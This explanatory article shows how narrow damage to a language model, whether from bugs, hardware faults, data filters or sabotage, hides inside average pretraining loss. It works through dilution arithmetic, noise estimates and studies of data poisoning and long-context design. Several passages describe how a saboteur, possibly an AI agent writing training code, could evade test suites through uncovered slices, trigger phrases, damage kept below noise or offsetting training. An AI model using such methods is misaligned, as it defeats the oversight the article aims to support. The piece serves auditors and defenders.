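# Detecting narrow damage to a language model that its average pretraining loss does not show

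## What average loss measures and what counts as narrow damage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and code, a stage called pretraining. They track this stage mainly through the average loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text it is given. The average covers everything in the sample, including contract law, Python and football reports, so a fault that spoils the model's Welsh or arithmetic may hardly change it. Someone who has to vouch for a training run, or for a change to the training code, therefore needs to know what goes into the average before deciding what else to check.

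### From one prediction to an average

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks produced by a separate program called the tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

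Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every other target token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Here is the same calculation for a text of five tokens, "The ship left port.", with invented probabilities. (A marker that opens the text gives the model something from which to predict the first word.)

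| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| ship | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| left | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| port | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The losses of the five tokens add up to 9.433, so the average loss is 1.887 nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A token to which the model assigned probability 1 would add nothing to the total, and there is no upper limit to what an improbable token can add. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, here about 6.6. This means the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 6.6 equally likely tokens each time. The average loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

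Both figures depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second model gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first, but its vocabulary has "left port" as a single token. The total loss is still 9.433 nats, but it is now averaged over four tokens, so the average loss rises to 2.358 and the perplexity to 10.6, even though the second model predicts the sentence equally well. Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing the total loss in bits by the length of the text in bytes. The total loss is 9.433 / 0.693 = 13.61 bits and the sentence is 19 bytes long, including spaces and the full stop, so both models get 0.716 bits per byte.

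Every token counts equally in the average, however much it matters to a reader, so a digit in a drug dose has the same weight as a comma. Improvements on some tokens can also offset declines on others. If the first model had given "The" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.40, one probability would have doubled and the other halved, and the average loss would have been the same.

### Training loss, held-out loss and downstream tests

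Training loss is the average loss on the batches the model is currently learning from. It makes a model that has memorised repeated passages look better than it is. It also changes with the mix of data, so a jump in the curve may only mean that the text became harder. Held-out loss is the average loss on text that the developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. Because this text stays fixed, it allows a fair comparison between two models, as long as neither has trained on a copy of it.

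Downstream tests, unlike average loss, measure how well a model performs tasks such as answering questions, translating a passage or repairing a program. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely on these tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A fault introduced during reinforcement learning therefore cannot show on the pretraining loss curve, which ends before that stage begins.

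### Why teams watch loss all the same

Loss is easy to measure. The training program already computes it at every step, since it is the quantity that training reduces, and measuring it on held-out text requires no graders or written answers. Loss is also continuous, whereas most test items are scored as right or wrong. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may well still give that answer and be marked correct, but the loss on that token rises by 0.41 nats.

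Loss also changes smoothly enough to predict. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which was not part of the training data, before the large run had finished. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes methods that predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with a thousand to ten thousand times less computing power. These methods rely on a power law, under which loss falls by a roughly constant fraction each time computing power is multiplied by a constant. A team with such a forecast can notice when a run strays from it, which is a safeguard against faults that hurt the model everywhere.

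The measure gained further standing in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) described the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for developers and published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models (models fresh from pretraining) since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), at the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these points in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as steeply. This means perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year, then by about 14 percent a year.

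People disagree about the cause of the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. A checker doesn't need to settle the cause, and the size of the numbers matters more here. For three years, progress on this measure was about two hundredths of a nat a year, so a change in the average that looks negligible on a chart can matter a good deal.

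The record also covers only one kind of text, because OpenAI measured all 13 models on held-out code from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, a distortion that bits per byte is designed to remove. The philosopher Toby Ord also objects that newer models train more heavily on code, so they look better on code than they would on other text.

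There is some evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, computed tokenizer-normalised perplexity for the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models, using nine datasets grouped into three mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous). Scores on the three mixes correlated strongly, and scores on single datasets also correlated, though not always as well. This supports using code as a stand-in for general progress, but it is much less reassuring for someone looking for damage. The 19 models differ in size and release date, and such differences tend to raise or lower scores on every kind of text together. Narrow damage changes scores on one kind of text without the others, so the usual correlation fails. The weaker correlations between some single datasets also suggest that a broad mix can hide differences between the datasets in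 it.

A model with a high loss can still be capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

### Narrow degradation

A slice is a defined part of the data or tests, such as one language, one programming language or one kind of question. Someone has to choose what each slice includes. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity on English text and code, treats its 546 domains as distinct for simplicity, although some overlap. For example, academic papers appear in more than one source.

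Narrow damage is a loss of ability, or a change in behaviour, confined to a small part of what people use the model for. It comes in four kinds, and a hypothetical example of each follows.

- **A domain.** A new filter against spam pages also discards pages full of numbers and abbreviations, among them most tables of children's drug doses. The model still writes well about medicine but gets paediatric doses wrong.
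- **A language.** A clean-up step strips accents from the training text. English barely changes. Yoruba, which uses accents to mark tone and so to tell words apart, becomes ambiguous, and the model starts to confuse them.
- **A skill.** An error in the code that tracks token positions leaves short passages intact, but the model can no longer find a fact stated 50,000 tokens earlier, whatever the subject and whatever the language.
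- **A trigger.** The model writes sound code except when the request contains the name of one particular software library. Then it leaves out the check on who is allowed to log in.

These cases call for different searches. To find damage to one domain or language, a checker can sort held-out text by domain or language and compute the loss on each group. Long-range recall is not confined to one group, so it needs its own test. Even a purpose-written test will miss damage that depends on a trigger unless it includes the library's name, and the checker may have no reason to suspect that name over any other.

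General degradation, by contrast, lowers the model's performance across most of its uses. Setting the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) too high typically causes it. If the data is divided into fifty slices of equal size, a rise in loss of 0.02 nats on every slice raises the average by 0.02 nats, and so does a rise of one nat on a single slice. Users would have trouble noticing the first change, because the right token keeps about 98 percent of its former probability. In the second case, the right token keeps only about 37 percent on the damaged slice, so the model works badly for anyone who depends on that slice.

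The two differ in degree, and a real fault can do both at once. Either way, damage is a difference between two models. A loss of 3 nats on Yoruba may point to a fault or only mean that the model was trained on little Yoruba. To tell which, the checker needs a reference run, which is a trusted training run or model to compare with the suspect one.

### Where the damage comes from

A software bug can mishandle one kind of input and process the rest correctly, as in the accents example. A hardware fault, such as a processor that occasionally returns a wrong result without an error, can corrupt a few of the weights or a few training steps. Compression, which stores the weights in fewer bits or deletes some of them to make the model cheaper to run, can do the most harm on material that was rare in training. A change to the data can remove the only good source for a subject or add bad sources that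 far outnumber it. A person with access to the code or the data, or an AI agent that writes the code, can cause any of these problems on purpose.

Even accidental faults are easy to mistake for chance variation. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse and less consistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this first looked like normal variation in performance but was caused by three separate bugs, each of which degraded the output only some of the time. The bugs were in the systems that served the models to users, so they could not have shown up in a pretraining loss curve. They were hidden by the noise floor, which is the size of the differences that appear between runs or measurements when nothing of interest has changed.

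A clean test result is weaker evidence against sabotage than against accidental damage. Suppose a test suite covers 60 of the 100 slices that matter. An accidental fault that is equally likely to affect any slice has a 60 percent chance of affecting one that the suite covers. A saboteur who has read the list of tests picks one of the other 40, so the suite misses the damage. The saboteur can also keep the damage too small to distinguish from noise, or make it appear only in response to a trigger, as experiments with poisoned training data have done. A little extra training on common text can also offset the damage's effect on average loss, because improvements on some text cancel out damage on other text.

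Adding more tests of the kind that the saboteur already knows does little against this. Tests that the people working on the run have never seen restore some of the lost chance of detection, as does looking for the cause of the damage as well as its symptoms. Larsen and colleagues reach a similar view about a company that inflates its perplexity to keep a strong model under an agreed limit. They conclude that, unless one relies on the company's good faith, competent auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. They add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might change its tokenizer or training objective for ordinary reasons. Sabotage can also be hard to identify, because a filter that drops most Tamil pages could reflect malice or a poor language detector, and the code may look identical in either case.

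## How far narrow damage can move the average

Suppose a filter has dropped most of the Tamil pages from a training set, and the model predicts Tamil badly as a result. The resulting rise in average loss is Tamil's share of the measured text multiplied by the increase in loss on Tamil, and this product is usually very small.

### The dilution formula

Take a sample of text in which a fraction *f* of the tokens belongs to one slice. The average loss over the whole sample is a weighted mean:

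average loss = *f* × (loss on the slice) + (1 − *f*) × (loss on the rest)

If the loss on the slice rises by *d* nats and the loss on the rest stays the same, the average rises by *f* × *d*. This holds for any model and any cause of damage.

Suppose the slice holds 0.05 percent of the tokens, or one in every 2,000, and its loss rises by a full nat, which is severe damage. The average loss rises by 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005 nats, so a loss of 2 nats becomes 2.0005 and perplexity goes up by 0.05 percent. Even at the slow pace that METR measured for OpenAI's base models before February 2026, about 0.022 nats a year, ordinary progress offsets that increase in about eight days.

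The table gives the rise in the average, in nats, for other slices and other amounts of damage.

| Share of tokens in the slice | Slice loss up 0.1 | Slice loss up 0.5 | Slice loss up 1 | Slice loss up 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.05% | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

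Very small slices are common in real training data. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, comes with a training mix that includes 30 languages besides English web text. Russian makes up 18 percent of the bytes, and Tamil about 0.07 percent, 266 times less. If the held-out text has the same mix of languages, and shares of bytes are close to shares of tokens, a one-nat rise in loss on Russian raises the average by 0.18 nats, while the same rise on Tamil raises it by 0.0007 nats.

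The fraction *f* depends on which text a checker measures, so the checker can change it. A sample with equal amounts of those 30 languages would raise Tamil's share to 3.3 percent. Equal sampling helps only when there are few slices. The Paloma benchmark has 546 domains. In a sample with equal amounts of each, every domain would hold 0.18 percent of the text, and a one-nat rise in the loss on one domain would again move the average by less than 0.002 nats.

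### Why common tokens dominate

The same dilution happens within the vocabulary. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), who built Paloma, added up a 7-billion-parameter model's loss over every occurrence of each vocabulary entry, or type. About 5 percent of the types accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

Common types contribute more to the total loss than rare ones, despite having a lower loss per occurrence. A type's contribution is its loss per occurrence multiplied by its number of occurrences, and the number of occurrences varies far more between types. In an invented example, "the" occurs 40,000 times in a million tokens with an average loss of 1 nat, and the name of a rare drug occurs five times with an average loss of 8 nats. "The" then contributes 40,000 nats and the drug name 40. If the model forgets the drug name and its loss rises to 12 nats, the total grows by 20 nats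 and the average by 0.00002 nats. An improvement of 0.0005 nats per occurrence on "the" would cancel that increase.

Rare types can get worse while the average improves. Magnusson and colleagues compared two models from the same family and found that the 7-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter one on every domain. Yet the smaller model was better at predicting between 8.5 and 32.1 percent of the types, depending on the source of the text, and its advantage was most common among rare types. For some words, the larger model's loss even rose during training. Chance does not explain all of this, since some of the affected types were frequent. In one collection, the smaller model was better at predicting the pronoun "I", which occurs there 14,703 times.

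### Three kinds of noise

Even when nothing is wrong, the average loss varies between training steps, between runs with different random seeds, and between samples of held-out text. Whether anyone would notice a rise of 0.0005 nats depends on the size of this variation.

Training loss varies from step to step because each batch contains different text and each step changes the weights a little. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a harmless spike during the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. The loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation. The usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012 nats, or 24 times the rise in the worked example, even though each batch held 33.5 million tokens.

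Averaging over many steps reduces this noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. To reduce the noise from 0.012 nats to a third of the 0.0005-nat rise caused by the damage, a checker would have to average about 5,200 steps. Over the last 190,000 steps or so of the same run, the loss fell from 1.01 to 0.98, or about 0.0008 nats per 5,200 steps, so ordinary learning would lower the loss by more than the damage raised it.

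Automatic alarms on training loss are even coarser. The K2 Team's monitor sent a warning when the loss stayed above 0.95 for five steps in a row and went above 0.99 at least once. From a normal level of 0.89, that takes a rise of at least 0.06 nats, and a slice with 0.05 percent of the tokens could cause that rise only if its own loss rose by 120 nats. The alarm is meant to catch a run that is failing. Changes to the data can also hide narrow damage. The team updated its data mix partway through, and the loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase but 0.98 at the end of the second, a difference 200 times the rise in the example.

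**Between seeds.** A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training text. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models with slightly different losses. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, measured the spread in these losses by training one small model five times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) includes a similar test on a larger model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) includes a test in which each run also drew a fresh sample of training text.

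| Model and training text | Runs | Standard deviation of final loss, in nats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 5 | 0.0027 | Ajroldi and colleagues |
| 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 5 | 0.0082 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, repeated | 3 at each batch size | 0.0002 to 0.0032 | *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* |

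The lowest figure, 0.0002, deserves little weight because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. The others are all above 0.0005, and they depend on the training settings in ways that are hard to predict. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much variation with smaller batches or higher learning rates, whereas in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* the spread was widest with the largest batches (which also had the highest learning rate). Five runs of a 111-million-parameter model in *Straight to Zero* (2025) differed very little, except where a high, constant learning rate made the loss spike. A checker who needs the standard deviation should measure it on the model and settings being checked.

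Fixing part of the randomness barely reduces the variation between runs, because a small disturbance anywhere is enough to change how a run turns out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a standard deviation of 0.0076 nats when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both changed.

Large models are too expensive to train several times just to measure noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) estimate it more cheaply from the fluctuation among a single run's last few saved versions. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each and found that this fluctuation closely tracked the variation between seeds. They measured this on benchmark scores, so applying it to loss is an extrapolation.

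Without such a measurement, a team can dismiss real damage as noise. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Argonne National Laboratory moved a 2-billion-parameter model to new training software. The loss curves from the old and new software differed by about 0.02 nats, which the team accepted as "within run-to-run noise". That may have been correct, since these were training curves, which also include noise between steps. But 0.02 nats is more than twice the largest standard deviation in the table, and a difference of that size could hide a one-nat rise in loss on 2 percent of the text.

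A model's average loss varies slightly with the sample of held-out text used to measure it. Even with 204,800 sequences, or 838 million tokens, Ajroldi and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.00063 nats for one small model's average loss, which is larger than 0.0005 nats.

Comparing two models on the same text is more precise. A hard passage is usually hard for both, so most of the sampling error cancels when the checker subtracts one loss from the other. How much remains depends on how strongly the two models' losses correlate across sequences. The figure of 0.00063 implies that the losses of single sequences had a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.0003 nats, and with 0.99 it would be about 0.0001.

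### What more text can and cannot do

A larger held-out sample reduces only the sampling error. Magnusson and colleagues scored a model on repeated samples of web text and found that the variance of its perplexity fell in inverse proportion to the sample size, so four times as much text halves the sampling error. More text does not reduce the difference between seeds, because runs with different seeds produce different models. Even unlimited text would only allow that difference to be measured exactly.

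Loss is noisy from step to step because both the batches and the weights change. Scoring saved versions of the model on fixed held-out text removes the noise from changing batches, but the noise from changing weights remains, however large the held-out sample is.

Variation between seeds limits how small a change a comparison of two runs can detect. If each run's loss has a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, the difference between two healthy runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0038 nats (√2 times as large). A checker who ignores differences below two standard deviations will miss a rise of up to 0.0076 nats. If that rise comes entirely from a slice with 1 percent of the tokens, the slice's own loss could rise by 0.76 nats. For a slice with 0.05 percent, it could rise by 15 nats. Guessing blindly among 200,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only 12.2 nats, so the model could lose all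 ability to predict that slice without the checker noticing.

Suppose that seeds play no part and sampling error is the only obstacle. Averaging still makes detection very expensive. Let the loss on single tokens have standard deviation *s*, and treat the tokens as independent. A checker who measures *m* tokens from the slice alone is looking for a rise of *d* against an error of *s*/√*m*. A checker who measures *n* tokens of mixed text is looking for a rise of *f* × *d* against an error of *s*/√*n*. The two have the same chance of success when

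*f* × *d* × √*n* / *s* = *d* × √*m* / *s*, which gives *n* = *m* / *f*²

If a slice makes up 1 percent of the tokens, detecting damage to it takes 10,000 times as many tokens of mixed text as of text from the slice alone. At 0.05 percent, the factor is 4 million, so if 100,000 tokens from the slice are enough to reveal the damage, it takes 400 billion tokens of mixed text.

One factor of 1/*f* arises because the slice is rare, so a checker has to read 200 million mixed tokens to find 100,000 from it. The other comes from the unrelated tokens, which add noise but no evidence. Labelling each token with its slice removes the second factor, and collecting text directly from the slice removes both.

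### A worked case: 250 poisoned documents

Experiments with poisoned training data give an extremely small value of *f*. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so *f* was about 0.0000016.

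The poisoned documents contained tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A model can do no better than give each token in the vocabulary the same probability, which results in a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats, per random token. If every token in the poisoned documents had this loss, together they would contribute 0.0000016 × 12.2, or about 0.00002 nats, to the average training loss. This estimate is generous because each document also began with some ordinary text, which is easier to predict.

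A poisoned document makes up a larger share of the batch that contains it than of the whole training set. At 12.2 nats a token, one document adds about 20,500 nats to the batch's total loss. In a batch of 33.5 million tokens, the size the K2 Team used for its largest model, this raises the average loss per token at that step by about 0.0006 nats. The loss in that run usually fluctuated by 20 times as much between steps.

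Smaller batches would make the document somewhat easier to detect. In a batch of 2.1 million tokens, the document raises the loss by about 0.01 nats. But smaller batches are also noisier. Scaling the K2 figure by the square root of the batch size gives a fluctuation of about 0.05 nats, which is still five times the rise.

The effect is even smaller on held-out text. If the trigger phrase never appears in that text, *f* is zero, and the hidden behaviour adds nothing to the average loss, however harmful it is.

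### Objections

The formula assumes that the loss on the rest of the text stays the same, but a neural network uses many of the same weights for every kind of text. Damage that mainly affects Tamil may therefore also raise the loss slightly on other text. If the loss on the rest rises by *r* nats, the average rises by *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *r*. In the worked example, an *r* of 0.01 nats would raise the average by 0.0105 nats, 21 times as much as the slice does by itself.

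Studies of faulty hardware give this objection some support. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent calculation errors during training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some errors caused short spikes in the loss or spread invalid numbers through the calculation, both of which a monitor can easily catch. Others made the weights diverge persistently.

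Damage to shared weights does not always show in the average loss, though. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used faulty machines from a production fleet, and the pretraining loss stayed similar to a healthy run's while the weights drifted from their correct values. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the corruption can surface later as a spike, or stay hidden and lower the quality of the final model.

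The Argonne team had a software fault of this sort. A rounding problem kept the scaling weights in the normalisation layers at exactly 1, their starting value, for more than 17,000 steps. Foreman and colleagues report that the loss curves looked reasonable throughout, although scores on a science test stayed at the level of guessing. A curve that looks reasonable on its own is weak evidence, though, and comparing it with one from a healthy run might have exposed the fault sooner.

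Some large models also share their weights across tokens less than the objection implies. The K2 Team's largest model has 192 groups of weights, called experts, in most of its layers, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. If tokens spread evenly over the 192 experts, a fault in one of them directly affects about 4 percent of tokens. *r* can also be negative. A filter that drops Tamil pages leaves room for more English ones, and a 0.0005-nat drop in loss on everything else is enough to hide a one-nat rise on the slice.

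The objection is right that average loss can catch faults that spread, so it is worth continuing to monitor. But in such cases most of the rise comes from slight harm everywhere, and the average would not show that one slice had been harmed a hundred times as much as the rest.

Loss has no upper limit, so severe enough damage to even a small slice of the data can show in the average. Magnusson and colleagues measured a perplexity of 391,171 for one of their models on a set of scientific papers, which is a loss of 12.9 nats. A 10-nat rise on only 0.08 percent of the tokens would lift the average by 0.0076 nats, the limit worked out above for two runs with different seeds. A careful comparison could therefore reveal that a model had completely lost a fairly small language.

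Damage can harm users even when *d* is small. On a 500-token page about a medicine, for example, the probability of the correct digit in the dose might fall from 0.9 to 0.01 while every other prediction stays as good as before. The model would then almost always get the dose wrong. The loss on that token rises by 4.5 nats, but the average for the page rises by only 0.009. If such pages make up 0.05 percent of the sample, the overall average rises by 0.0000045 nats.

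A paired comparison is the best way to deal with noise. If the standard error of the difference is about 0.0001 nats, as in the favourable case above, a rise of 0.0005 nats is clearly detectable. The method works even better when the two models give identical probabilities outside the damaged slice. The unrelated text then adds no noise to the difference, and the amount of mixed text needed falls from about *m*/*f*² to about *m*/*f*. This can happen when someone edits a few weights of a finished model or changes the code that serves it. Neither change involves new training, so there is also no variation between seeds.

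A change to the training code is harder to judge because it usually requires comparing two separate runs. Separate runs nearly always differ measurably, and a new seed alone can easily produce a difference of 0.0005 nats. Repeating the runs would in principle average this out, but with a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, bringing the standard error of the difference down to a third of 0.0005 nats would take more than 500 runs of each version.

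Even a firmly established rise in average loss doesn't show how the damage is distributed. An increase of 0.0005 nats could come from a rise of one nat on 0.05 percent of the text, 0.05 nats on 1 percent, or 0.0005 nats on everything. It could also come from a rise of three nats on 0.05 percent, partly offset by an improvement of 0.001 nats on the rest. To tell these cases apart, the checker has to sort the losses by slice and estimate the noise in each slice separately.

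## Abilities that pretraining loss does not measure

Sorting losses by slice can reveal damage only if the text contains something the damaged ability would help to predict. In the earlier example, a model can no longer find a fact stated 50,000 tokens back. If the held-out passages are at most 8,192 tokens long, no prediction depends on anything that distant, so *f* in the dilution formula is zero, as it is for a trigger phrase that the text does not contain. Sorting the losses by language, subject or type of word doesn't help, since every group still comes from short passages.

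Other abilities don't exist yet when pretraining ends. Developers usually teach a model to handle very long documents, follow instructions and reason step by step in later stages of training, which start from the pretrained weights. A mistake during pretraining can make those weights a poor starting point for a later stage even though they predict ordinary text well.

A data-processing bug can also keep a model from learning an ability and delete the examples that would have tested for it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes code that deleted every system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). Held-out conversations processed by the same code would also have had no system messages, so the loss on them could have looked normal. The team found the bug by chatting with partly trained versions of the model.

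### Long-context ability in 26 similar models

The most detailed evidence concerns context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, at the Allen Institute for AI. All 26 trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate. Each then trained on another 10 billion tokens in sequences of about 64,000 tokens, to extend its context length.

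The models differed mainly in four choices about attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones:

- **Normalisation.** Some models rescale the internal signals that attention compares when it picks out relevant earlier tokens, a step called QK norm.
- **Sharing.** In some models, several attention units use the same stored information about earlier tokens, which saves memory. This is grouped-query attention.
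- **Sliding windows.** In some models, three out of every four layers can look back only 4,096 tokens.
- **Passage length.** Some models saw passages of 4,096 tokens during pretraining, while the others saw 8,192.

None of these is exotic. At least one of the well-known Llama, Qwen and Olmo model families has made each choice.

Before the long-context training, the models performed nearly alike on 16 short benchmarks, with averages between roughly 0.67 and 0.70 bits per byte on the correct answers. After that training, Bertsch and colleagues ran HELMET, a set of long-context tests that includes question answering and learning from examples in the prompt. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

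They then checked how well earlier measurements predicted those scores, using R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line fit on a measurement accounts for. R² ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

| Measurement | R² with HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|
| Number of the four design choices present | 0.67 |
| Perplexity on WikiText (Wikipedia articles), the best of 11 held-out samples | 0.39 |
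| HELMET at 8K, before long-context training | 0.32 |
| Training loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Perplexity on academic texts and code | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Training loss at the end of long-context training | 0.06 |

An R² of 0.29 means that training loss predicts HELMET scores only slightly better than their average does. The 26 scores have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and predictions from each model's training loss would still typically be off by about 5.5 points.

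Sorting the held-out text by source barely helped. The best predictor among the 11 samples was a set of encyclopaedia articles, but this was probably partly luck, since all 11 were weak predictors and encyclopaedia articles are not an obvious test of long-range recall. Even the loss on long sequences predicted almost nothing. A likely reason is that most tokens in a long document are predictable from the nearby text, so the few that depend on a distant passage barely affect the average. LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that counts only those few tokens, agreed closely with HELMET.

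Noise may explain much of the weak correlation for the short tests, but not for training loss. Bertsch and colleagues trained four pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights. Within a pair, results on the short tests differed by as much as 58 percent of the range across all 26 models. Training loss differed by less than 3 percent of its range on average, so it precisely measured something other than long-context ability.

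The long-context scores were noisy too. Hugging Face found that HELMET results varied between base models trained with different seeds, and used another test, RULER, instead. In OlmPool, changing the starting weights moved long-context scores by 7.7 percent of their range on average and 17 percent at most, which on HELMET would be about 2 and 4.5 points. That is enough to cast doubt on small differences between designs, but not on a gap of 26.5 points. RULER also showed a similar pattern.

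More training didn't close the gap. After 50 billion tokens of long-context training, the worst design still scored lower than a Llama-style design had after 1 billion. In longer pretraining runs, the difference between two of the designs stayed fairly steady from 140 billion tokens to 2 trillion.

### What OlmPool implies for damage

The differences in OlmPool came from design choices, not from faults or sabotage. Each choice has a legitimate purpose, such as steadier training or lower running costs. The results show that changes to attention can cut a long-context score by almost half while loss and short benchmarks give little warning, but they don't show how often a bug or an attack harms long-context ability. A bug that restricted attention in a similar way would presumably be just as hard to find from the loss, since the loss doesn't depend on why the code changed.

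A saboteur could also exploit the way these choices combine, and would have an ordinary engineering reason for each one. Bertsch and colleagues found that sliding windows lowered scores by only 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by about 9 points on average in models with it. The worst model combined both with a form of QK norm. Someone who tested each change separately against the original design could approve all three and still get a badly weakened model.

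OlmPool also suggests running the later stage early as a check, on a copy of a partly trained model. Bertsch and colleagues got meaningful long-context scores by extending a model after only 70 billion tokens of pretraining, although the gap between designs was smaller at that point than later. A trial extension of 10 billion tokens adds half a percent to the token count of a 2-trillion-token run, and somewhat more to its total computation because long sequences take more computation per token.

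The other check is to inspect the changes made to a model. Counting how many of the four changes a model contained predicted its score better than any measurement taken before the long-context training. The count still predicted scores fairly well (R² = 0.61) when each model's score was left out of the fit used to predict it. But this check requires knowing which changes to count, and Bertsch and colleagues learned that by training the models.

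### Hardware faults behind a normal perplexity

Hardware faults are a more direct test because they are unambiguously damage. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI training. They recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results that the chip's own error detection did not catch. They then inserted such errors into real training runs, as if one of the 16 processors were defective. Some defects corrupted every training step, while others corrupted only a small fraction of steps.

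The experiment consisted of 7,664 complete runs of two small models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million), trained on Wikipedia text. Depending on the model and the number format used in calculations, between 57 and 76 percent of runs finished with perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value, 28.54. Tyagi and colleagues chose that margin because fault-free runs varied by up to 1 percent.

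Most of the remaining runs crashed. With GPT-2 Small in 16-bit FP16, about 17 percent crashed and 11 percent finished with a perplexity outside the margin. With the coarser 8-bit FP8, 42 percent crashed and only 0.5 percent finished outside the margin. Crashes are expensive but obvious, so nobody releases the resulting model by mistake.

Tyagi and colleagues tested whether a normal perplexity meant a healthy model. They grouped faulty runs by the shape of their loss curves and gave versions of GPT-2 Medium two further tests: the Children's Book Test, in which the model supplies a missing word in a story, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which it identifies what a pronoun refers to. Models whose loss had spiked and then kept rising did badly, as expected. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered, and models whose weights had drifted gradually while the loss curve looked healthy, ended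 with near-normal perplexity but still scored below the fault-free models on both tests.

This does not mean that 57 to 76 percent of faulty runs produced worse models, because many of those runs had very rare errors and the downstream tests covered examples of each type of loss curve, not every run with normal perplexity. The tests also used only one model, GPT-2 Medium, and one number format, BF16. GPT-2 Medium is not much larger than GPT-2 Small, which was too weak to get meaningful scores, so chance may account for part of the differences.

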